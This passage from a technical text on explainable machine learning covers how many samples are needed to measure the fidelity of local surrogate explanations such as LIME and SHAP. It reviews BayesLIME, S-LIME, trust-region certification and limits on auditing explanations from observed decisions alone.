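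The assumed range is a bigger problem. Sengupta and colleagues write that cosine distance automatically lies between 0 and 1, but it can reach 2 when two explanations point in opposite directions, and doubling the range quadruples the number of samples needed. The guarantee also doesn't cover some of their own results, which are far outside the range. Random explanations had an average drift of 7.1 on brain recordings and 32.6 on motion-sensor data.

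### BayesLIME and the number of perturbations still needed

Some methods choose the sample size while they run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced BayesLIME, which gives each of LIME's coefficients a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. The user states how narrow the intervals should be. BayesLIME then fits a surrogate to a small number $S$ of perturbations and estimates how many more it needs:

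$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S.$$

Here $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the surrogate on the first $S$ perturbations, $\bar\pi$ is their average weight, $W$ is the requested width and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals. The formula follows from the standard error of a regression slope. Each feature is present with probability one half, so it has variance ¼. After $n$ perturbations, the squared standard error of its coefficient is therefore about $4s^2/(\bar\pi n)$. Setting this equal to $(W/z)^2$, solving for $n$ and subtracting $S$ gives $G$.

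For example, if 200 perturbations give $s^2=0.01$ and $\bar\pi=0.25$, then $W=0.02$ requires about 1,537 perturbations in total, or 1,337 more. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the equation it is 1.96 standard errors, the distance from the middle of the interval to one end. Making the whole interval 0.02 wide requires four times as many perturbations in total.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and checking whether they contained the coefficients computed from 10,000. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained those coefficients 91.4% to 97.2% of the time across 13 groups of data, including two tabular datasets, photographs and handwritten digits. They also tested $G$ on 100 images of the digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations. The estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the widest target interval and from 200 to 20,000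 for narrower ones, so any fixed default would be too small for some images and larger than necessary for others.

After the additional perturbations, the intervals were about as wide as requested. This confirms that the formula extrapolates well from a small sample, but the method computes both the predicted and the final width by assuming that misfit behaves like noise. If this assumption caused an error as large as it did for the slope on $z_2$ in the running example, the total sample would be 36% too small.

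### S-LIME and the choice of features

Zhou, Hooker and Wang's *S-LIME* (2021), short for Stabilized-LIME, is instead designed to make LIME select the same features on every run. It is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME. LIME can select features one at a time, adding the feature most correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. If two features are nearly tied, a new random sample may reverse their order.

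S-LIME tests the gap between the two leading candidates at each step. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be their estimated correlations with the unexplained part, and let $\hat\tau^2$ be the variance of the difference between the two features' contributions from a single sample. A repeat run has its own sampling error, so the gap between two runs has twice the usual variance. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

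$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\tau^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance that the order would reverse. If the gap is only $Z$ times the square root, with $Z<Z_\alpha$, the program increases the sample to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z}\right)^2$$

and starts the selection again. With 1,000 samples and $Z=0.8$, for instance, it would move to about 4,230. Two equally important features would need an unlimited sample, so the user sets a maximum.

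Zhou and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer 20 times and measured how much the selected features overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical sets. For the top five features, the average overlap was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. On a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, LIME scored 0.26 and 0.18 for two patients, and S-LIME scored 1.0 and 0.78. LIME always used 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network, so larger samples would probably produce some of the improvement even without S-LIME's test.

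The overall error rate is also higher than the rate for a single test. Selecting five features takes five tests, and if each has a 5% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake could be about 23%. S-LIME also compares only the top two candidates at each step. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction for comparing all the candidates, but left it out because it took more samples and they saw no loss of performance without it.

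### Why these rules don't set the precision of a score

BayesLIME stops sampling when the coefficients are precise, and S-LIME stops when the selected features are stable. Either can happen while the fidelity score is poor or badly measured. For the model that reports whether an odd number of five image regions is visible, BayesLIME's coefficient intervals would shrink around zero as the sample grew, but the explanation's $R^2$ would still be 0.

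The loan surrogate with the rare jump, for example, has a badly measured score. If its features are on or off with equal probability, all the weights are 1, and the pilot correctly estimates $s^2$ as 0.0029, then BayesLIME needs only about 111 perturbations for $W=0.02$. With that many perturbations, the estimated mean squared error still has a standard error of about 82% of the true value.

BayesLIME can also reduce the number of model calls by choosing perturbations whose outputs it is least able to predict. On photographs of French bulldogs, its measure of fit then settled within a couple of hundred calls, compared with more than 1,000 for random perturbations. But samples chosen this way don't follow the neighbourhood's distribution, so an auditor can't simply reuse them to score the explanation.

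Fixing the number of evaluation samples after a separate pilot run avoids favouring scores that look good by chance. Copying the stopping rule, and so drawing samples until the score's own error bar is narrow enough, does favour such scores when there are few samples. For the loan surrogate, every run that missed the jump in its first 100 samples would stop there and report too small an error.

### When the same samples choose the explanation

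Hoeffding's inequality applies to one explanation fixed in advance. If a program searches many explanations for the one with the lowest error on the sample, a guarantee has to cover every explanation the program could have chosen.

Suppose the program picks the best of $M$ ready-made surrogates. To keep the total chance of a misleading score below $\delta$, each surrogate can have a chance of only $\delta/M$, so for losses between 0 and 1 the sample size becomes

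$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\eta^2}.$$

There are about 75 million ways to choose five features out of 100. With one surrogate for each choice, a margin of 0.05 requires 4,366 samples instead of 738. The count increases only sixfold because it depends on the logarithm of $M$, the number of candidate surrogates. Adding features raises the count by increasing $M$.

Real surrogates have coefficients that vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) derive a bound for this case. Their inputs consist of $d$ yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and −1, and the model's output lies between −1 and 1. An explanation is a linear function with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients that exactly matches the model at the explained input. They define the loss as a quarter of the squared error. If no coefficient exceeds 1 in size, it is enough to have

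$$m\ge\frac{(k+1)^4}{4\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(16\ln(2d)+\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}\Bigr)$$

samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such explanation then has a true error no more than $\varepsilon$ above its in-sample error. The guarantee is one-sided, because it allows an explanation to be better than its in-sample score suggests.

The fourth power arises because a surrogate with $k$ coefficients can predict values as large as $k$, so its squared error can reach $(k+1)^2$. The required number of samples grows with the square of this error's range. Increasing $k$ from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of samples by 11, while increasing the number of features from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 42%.

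For $k=5$, $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the bound gives about 2.9 million samples. For a single explanation fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with the same worst-case range would require about 15,000. If the surrogate's predictions also stayed between −1 and 1, that number would drop to 185.

Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and their experiments support this. They explained neural networks on ten inputs from each of 16 tabular datasets with 12 to 1,652 features, using five coefficients and 5,000 samples. They compared an exact search, a faster approximate search and LIME. The average in-sample and fresh-sample errors never differed by more than 0.005.

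The differences were small and mostly in the expected direction. For the faster search, the fresh-sample error was higher than the in-sample error on nine datasets, lower on one and equal to three decimals on six. The largest gap was on a speed-dating dataset with 180 features, where the error was 0.205 in-sample and 0.210 on fresh samples. If misfit behaves like noise, fitting five coefficients chosen in advance would account for only about 0.0004 of this gap, so most of it probably comes from choosing which five of the 180 features to use. These figures are averages over ten inputs, and the gap for a single input could be larger.

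Koriche and colleagues also varied the sample size from 100 to 100,000 and measured how much the model's output varied among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the explained one. For their own two methods, this error stopped falling at about 1,000 samples on two datasets and about 5,000 on two others. On one of the latter two, the bound for the faster search with a margin of 0.01 was around $10^{11}$ samples. The experiment shows how many samples were enough to find a good explanation, but an auditor still has to calculate how many are needed to measure its score.

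With a fresh evaluation sample, the count for a single explanation applies again, however many candidates the program searched.

### Comparing two explanations

To compare how well two explanations fit, the auditor should score both on the same samples. Some samples fall where any linear surrogate fits badly, and an explanation that happens to be scored on more of them looks worse. With shared samples, these difficult cases affect both scores, so their effect largely cancels in the comparison. The auditor can also reuse the model's outputs, so the second score needs no extra model calls.

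Write $D_i=\ell_i^B-\ell_i^A$ for the difference between the two squared errors at sample $i$. The average of the $D_i$ estimates the difference in mean squared error, and its variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{n}=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(\ell^A,\ell^B)}{n}.$$

The covariance term is zero when the two explanations are scored on separate samples. Pairing therefore helps whenever the explanations tend to fail on the same samples, as similar surrogates usually do.

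In the running example, let explanation A be the best surrogate, $z_1+\tfrac13$, and let explanation B have a slightly smaller slope, $0.9z_1+\tfrac13$. The squared error of B exceeds that of A by

$$D=0.2\,z_1\bigl(z_2^2-\tfrac13\bigr)+0.01\,z_1^2.$$

The first term averages to zero, so the true difference is $0.01/3\approx0.0033$. The standard deviation of $D$ is 0.035, much smaller than those of the two squared errors, which are 0.095 and 0.101.

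In a typical run with 1,000 shared samples, A would have a mean squared error of 0.0889 (standard error 0.0030) and B would have one of 0.0922 (standard error 0.0032). The standard error of the paired difference is only 0.0011, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0012 to 0.0055 and excludes zero, even though the difference looks like noise when judged from the two separate scores and their standard errors. An auditor needs about 840 shared samples for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With separate samples, the auditor needs about 13,600 for each explanation, or 27,200 model calls in total.

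Although the interval excludes zero, the gap of 0.0033 is under 4% of either explanation's error, and most users would have no reason to care which one they received.

Shared samples also make $R^2$ easier to compare. Both scores have the same denominator, so the explanation with the lower mean squared error always has the higher $R^2$. But the comparison is unfair if only one explanation was fitted to the shared samples, because the fitting inflates its score.

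To compare methods over many inputs, the auditor should average the differences between their scores within each input, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages across inputs. Koriche and colleagues gave every method the same sample for a similar reason. On the COMPAS data, the fresh-sample error was 0.106 ± 0.068 for their exact search and 0.095 ± 0.047 for LIME. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten inputs and we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the difference of 0.011 has a standard error of 0.026. Much of that spread is probably there because some inputs are harder to explain than others. Subtracting one method's error from the other's on each input would remove that part of the spread and show whether LIME's advantage was consistent.

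Comparing many methods again risks choosing a winner by chance. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear different at the 5% level. Dividing 5% by the number of pairs gives a stricter threshold that keeps the overall error rate below 5%.

### A procedure for measuring a score

The following procedure measures one explanation's mean squared error, with the running example as an illustration.

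1. Fix the explanation, the neighbourhood, the score and the margin before drawing any evaluation samples. Here the margin is 0.01.
2. Draw a pilot sample of about 100 perturbations with a new random seed and record the squared errors. If two or three of them make up most of the total, the spread is unreliable and the pilot should be larger.
3. Calculate the standard deviation $s$ of the squared errors and the sample size $(1.96\,s/\eta)^2$. If $s=0.095$, this is 347. With 100 pilot samples the estimated variance is typically off by about 22% in this example, so answers from 270 to 420 are normal, and it is sensible to add a quarter to whatever the formula gives. For a weighted score, multiply the pilot's sample size by $(1.96\,\widehat{\text{SE}}/\eta)^2$, where $\widehat{\text{SE}}$ is the weighted standard error.
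4. Draw a fresh evaluation sample of that size with another seed, and leave out both the fitting sample and the pilot. A pilot with unusually small errors leads to a smaller final sample, so including it would give lucky pilots too much influence on the score.
5. Repeat the scoring with several more seeds while keeping the explanation fixed. The scores should vary by about $s/\sqrt n$, which is 0.005 for 347 samples. A much larger spread suggests that the pilot missed some large errors. Then refit the explanation with new seeds and score each version, to find out how much the explanation itself affects the result. For stratified or other evenly spread samples, the variation between independently randomised sets replaces $s/\sqrt n$ as the standard error.
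6. Report the score with its interval, the number of samples, the sampling distribution and any kernel formula, and state that the samples were fresh. For one evaluation sample of 347, the result might read "mean squared error 0.089, 95% interval 0.079 to 0.099, from 347 fresh samples drawn uniformly from the square". Report the variation between refitted explanations separately.

If the number of model calls is limited, the same formula gives the margin of error that the auditor can achieve. With ten samples, for instance, the auditor could estimate the mean squared error in this example only to within about 0.06.

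## When small failures matter or the model cannot be queried freely

Even an exact average can hide a small region where an explanation fails badly. Suppose the jump that the loan surrogate misses affects only 0.1% of the neighbourhood instead of 1%. The surrogate's estimate of default probability is still off by 0.5 there and by 0.02 elsewhere. Its true RMSE is 0.025, compared with 0.020 without the bad region. Few users would care about that difference, but applicants in the bad region get estimates that are wrong by 50 percentage points.

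Koriche and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), split the average error in a way that makes this easy to see. For any region $A$ of the neighbourhood,

$$\text{average error}=P(A)\times(\text{error inside }A)+(1-P(A))\times(\text{error outside }A).$$

The second term can't be negative, so the error inside $A$ is at most the average error divided by $P(A)$. When $P(A)$ is small, this bound allows large errors inside $A$ even if the average is low. Here the mean squared error is 0.00065, so in a region with probability 0.001 it could be as high as 0.65, equivalent to being wrong by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

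Someone who needs to know whether the explanation ever fails should instead measure the *failure rate*, the share of the neighbourhood where the surrogate's error exceeds some tolerance, such as 0.1.

### Finding a rare failure

If failures fill a share $p$ of the neighbourhood, one random sample misses them with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$ and 1,000 samples, this is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. To hit the region at least once with 95% probability, the auditor needs

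$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so 2,995 samples. A region ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

The same calculation works in reverse when the auditor has drawn $n$ samples and found no failures. A failure rate $p$ would produce such a clean sample with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds $1-0.05^{1/n}$. Since $\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$, that limit is approximately

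$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 1,000 samples fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. With the 347 samples that were enough to measure the running example's average, the limit would be 0.9%. If one of $n$ samples fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and if two fail, it rises to about $6.3/n$.

Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible spread, would give a limit of 3.9% from 1,000 clean samples. The $3/n$ rule also needs fresh, independent samples, and the auditor must choose the tolerance before looking at the errors.

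An auditor who already suspects a region can sample it directly. If the region makes up 0.1% of the neighbourhood, drawing 300 samples from inside it without finding a failure puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate there. The same number of samples drawn from the whole neighbourhood would most likely miss the region entirely.

### Searching for a trust region

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, turn the question around and look for the largest region in which an explanation never fails. They define fidelity at a single input as $1-|f(z)-g(z)|$ and choose a threshold $\theta$. The trust region is the largest box centred on the explained input $x$ in which fidelity never drops below $\theta$:

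$$\max w\quad\text{such that}\quad 1-|f(z)-g(z)|\ge\theta\ \text{ whenever } |z_j-x_j|\le w \text{ for every feature } j.$$

In the running example, $\theta=0.75$ allows an error of up to 0.25. The surrogate $z_1+\tfrac13$ has no trust region because its error at the centre is $\tfrac13$. The surrogate $z_1+\tfrac1{12}$ has an error of $|z_2^2-\tfrac1{12}|$, which stays within 0.25 until $z_2$ reaches ±0.577, so its trust region has a half-width of 0.577.

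Nobody can check a real black-box model at every point in a box, so Ecertify, the search by Dhurandhar and colleagues, tests a sample of points.

1. Check the explained input, and stop if the explanation fails there.
2. Query up to $Q$ points in a box. If none fails, accept the box and try one up to twice as wide, querying only the part outside the accepted box.
3. If a point fails, use it to set an upper limit on the half-width, and try a box halfway between that limit and the last accepted one.
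4. After a fixed number of boxes, return the largest accepted one.

They compare three ways of choosing the points. The first draws them uniformly. The second draws a few centres uniformly and samples a small cloud of points around each, doubling the number of centres every round. The third, an adaptive strategy, also samples around centres, but it repeatedly drops the half of the centres with the best fidelity and uses its remaining queries near the worst ones.

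### What the certificate assumes

For uniform queries, the guarantee is the miss probability again. Let $m$ be the true minimum fidelity in the box, and let $F(v)$ be the probability that a random query has fidelity $v$ or lower. The lowest fidelity found is within $\varepsilon$ of $m$ with probability at least

$$1-e^{-Q\,F(m+\varepsilon)}.$$

If the minimum is below the threshold by at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of wrongly accepting the box is at most $e^{-QF(m+\varepsilon)}$. With 1,000 queries and failures in 0.1% of the box, this bound is 37%.

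Nobody knows $F$, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. They replace $m$ with either the lowest value found or the threshold. But these samples contain no failures, because the search rejects any box where it finds one. If the samples missed a rare region, the fitted curve contains no direct evidence of it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also give a bound that uses the gap between the two lowest fidelities found instead of $F$. It holds only as the number of queries goes to infinity, and it weakens as features are added. With a gap of 0.001 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives a probability of 80% for 23 features but 15% for 195.

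A limit on how fast the model's output can change would guarantee a maximum surrogate error near the explained input without sampling. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and a linear surrogate with coefficient vector $\phi$ is exact at the explained input, the surrogate's error stays within 0.25 up to a distance of $0.25/(\lVert\phi\rVert+L)$. The auditor would have to get $L$ from the developer, since queries alone can't establish it.

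### A test with a known answer

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the search on an artificial model that sums $d$ features near the origin and an explanation that returns 0.75 times that sum. At $\theta=0.75$, the correct half-width is $1/d$, because the error is largest at the corners of the box, where every feature is at its limit. They used 10 to 10,000 queries per box, for up to ten boxes, so one certificate could take 100,000 model calls.

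With 100 features, the uniform strategy returned average half-widths between 0.010 and 0.012, close to the correct 0.01. This is not strong evidence that the sampling works, because uniform samples would almost never detect a box that is twice too wide. With a half-width of 0.02, fidelity at the worst corners is only 0.5, but a sample fails only if its 100 features sum to more than 1 in absolute value. The sum for a random point is typically about 0.12, and the chance of a failure is less than one in $10^{15}$ per query. The adaptive strategy's clouds are also too narrow to reach the corners.

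The accurate answers probably come from the rule for setting the upper limit. When a point fails, Dhurandhar and colleagues measure its distance from the explained input along each feature and set the limit to the smallest distance that exceeds the last accepted half-width. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, the first box almost always contains a failing point, and the smallest of that point's 100 distances averages about 0.01. The rule alone would then give roughly the correct answer in this test.

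The paper's comparison supports this explanation. When the search used the mean or the largest distance instead, it overestimated the half-width in high dimensions. Even with the smallest distance, the standard error over ten uniform runs was 0.003, so single runs differed by about 0.01. The average was close to the correct value, so some of those runs must have accepted boxes that were too wide.

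With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per box, the method's three strategies took between 5 and 113 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser searching for failures took 4,385 seconds.

On real data, LIME usually had wider trust regions than SHAP. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the explained input but becomes inaccurate sooner as the input changes. For one applicant in HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the explained input, so only SHAP had a trust region.

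Trust regions can also reduce computation by letting one explanation serve several inputs. On HELOC, reusing certified LIME explanations took about 80% fewer queries than explaining every applicant separately. Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the box, so some covered applicants were outside the certified region. They checked fidelity for these applicants directly, and it usually stayed above the threshold, which is better evidence for reuse than the certificate.

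### Auditing from decisions alone

An outside auditor may not be able to query the model at all. Suppose a consumer group collects loan applications, along with the bank's decisions and explanations. The group can't ask what the bank would have decided if an applicant had earned $5,000 more, so it can only look for a similar applicant who did earn that much.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data such an audit needs. They study models with two possible outputs, where each explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the input $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the model there. The *local loss* is the probability that the two disagree on a real data point in the region:

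$$L(x)=P\bigl(g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr).$$

The auditor sets a limit, $\gamma$, on acceptable local loss. The *explainability loss* is the share of inputs whose local loss is $\gamma$ or more. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

The auditing method splits the data in two. For each input in the first part, it finds the points from the second part that fall in the region of that input's explanation and counts how many times the explanation and the model disagree on them. It skips inputs with too few such points, then reports the share of the remaining inputs whose disagreement rate exceeds $\gamma$.

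The amount of data depends mainly on the *local mass*, the probability that a random data point falls in the region. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest local mass of any explanation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

data points, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the relative tolerance on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the reported share. If every region holds at least a tenth of the data, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and both tolerances are 0.1, the full formula gives about 2.6 million points for 95% confidence. This is partly because the proof is loose. The method needs about 13,000 points in each region, which 140,000 points in the second part would normally supply.

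The lower bound applies to every auditing method. With $\varepsilon$ as the larger of the two tolerances, there is always some model and explainer for which the audit gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time if

$$n\le\frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}}.$$

For small tolerances, the required data therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

Pooling evidence from many regions does not get around this when each region contains few data points. Suppose that in one case, every explanation disagrees with the model on 10% of its region. In another, half the explanations disagree on 20% of their regions and the rest agree with the model everywhere. If $\gamma=0.15$, the explainability loss is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second, but with only one comparison per region, the auditor sees 10% disagreement in both. The proof uses more elaborate pairs of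 cases that stay indistinguishable until some region contains many data points.

### Why small regions make the audit infeasible

To see how small local mass can get, suppose each applicant has $d$ independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an explanation for the average applicant covers everyone within a distance of 1.

| Features | Share of applicants in the region | Expected number among a million |
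|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 90,000 |
| 10 | 0.017% | 172 |
| 20 | 0.000000017% | 0.00017 |

Regions away from the average applicant are even emptier. With 20 features, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one pair among a million applicants lies within a distance of 1, so the group would probably have no comparisons with which to test its million explanations. If $\lambda$ equals the last share in the table and both tolerances are 0.01, even 37 million applicants may not be enough, according to the lower bound.

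Real features are correlated, which makes applicants more alike and raises the local mass. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which the model's output varies almost randomly inside each region. A smoother model could be easier to audit, but the auditor would have to assume that it is smooth.

The bank could make its regions larger, but the explanations might then stop matching the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For some inputs, any linear explanation over a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the ball's data or has a local mass of at most $3^{1-d}$. With 20 features, that mass is less than one in a billion, but the gaps between the spheres are also less than a millionth of their radius. The example therefore shows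 that the conflict is possible, but doesn't show that ordinary credit models have it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are also tiny for image explanations, but don't measure those regions.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) refines this result for explanations that predict one class throughout a region, such as "applicants like this are refused". The auditor must then estimate the average decision in each region. The paper proves that the data needed depends on how many inputs one can pick so that none lies in another's region. Only certain sets of inputs count, such as those whose regions contain both decisions. If one region covers everyone, a small sample is enough, but thousands of small, separate regions with mixed decisions need far more data.

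Bressan and colleagues average their accuracy target over inputs, so a single region containing very few inputs has little effect on it. In the earlier bounds, that region would determine $\lambda$ and make the audit look infeasible. Their results still support the negative conclusion when most regions are small, and they leave linear explanations as an open problem.

### What free queries solve

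An auditor who can query the model can generate inputs in the region instead of waiting for real applicants to fall there. The local mass then no longer affects the number of samples needed. The 738 queries that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of 0.05 are enough, however small the region is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors should have more access to the model.

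However freely the model can be queried, someone still has to choose which region to test. If the bank chooses after seeing the model, it can shrink the region until the explanation matches the model perfectly. In the extreme case, the region contains only the applicant, and the explanation just repeats the decision. An audit should therefore report the region's size along with the fidelity score.

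Generated inputs may also be unrealistic, whereas the local loss measures disagreement on real data. Drawing from the real distribution and keeping only the points inside the region would again take too many draws. With 20 features, it would take about six billion to get one point near the average applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule, tests image explanations by superimposing parts of one photograph on others. Its regions therefore contain many inputs, but hardly any are natural photographs.

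A dishonest bank could exploit those unrealistic inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that are always equal in the real data. By changing the model's outputs only where the features differ, the bank could change a SHAP explanation without changing the prediction for any real person.

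Günther and colleagues also call an explanation informative if, beyond the prediction itself, it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the recipient still considers possible, measured by how well those models can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one input isn't informative, because the function could change direction immediately outside that point. If the model's slope has a known limit, the gradient becomes informative when the developer also guarantees a radius within which the gradient changes slowly. Sampling could disprove such a guarantee but not prove it.

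For rules like those from Anchors, they prove that one that holds for less than 100% of its region isn't informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. But 1,000 samples without a failure show only that a rule holds for at least 99.7% of its region, and no finite number of samples can establish 100%. This standard is very strict. An applicant who learns that 99.7% of people covered by a rule were refused has learned something useful, even if a deep enough tree could still give almost any answer for a particular person.

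*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when to trust an explanation. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a limit that a new case will meet with a stated probability. The method certifies a lower limit on faithfulness and an upper limit on instability, and the system abstains when conditions differ too much from those it was calibrated on. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the past ones, apart from a limited shift. Conformal guarantees also usually hold on average over all cases, so if 5% of explanations are allowed to fall short, that 5% could all come from the same small group of applicants.
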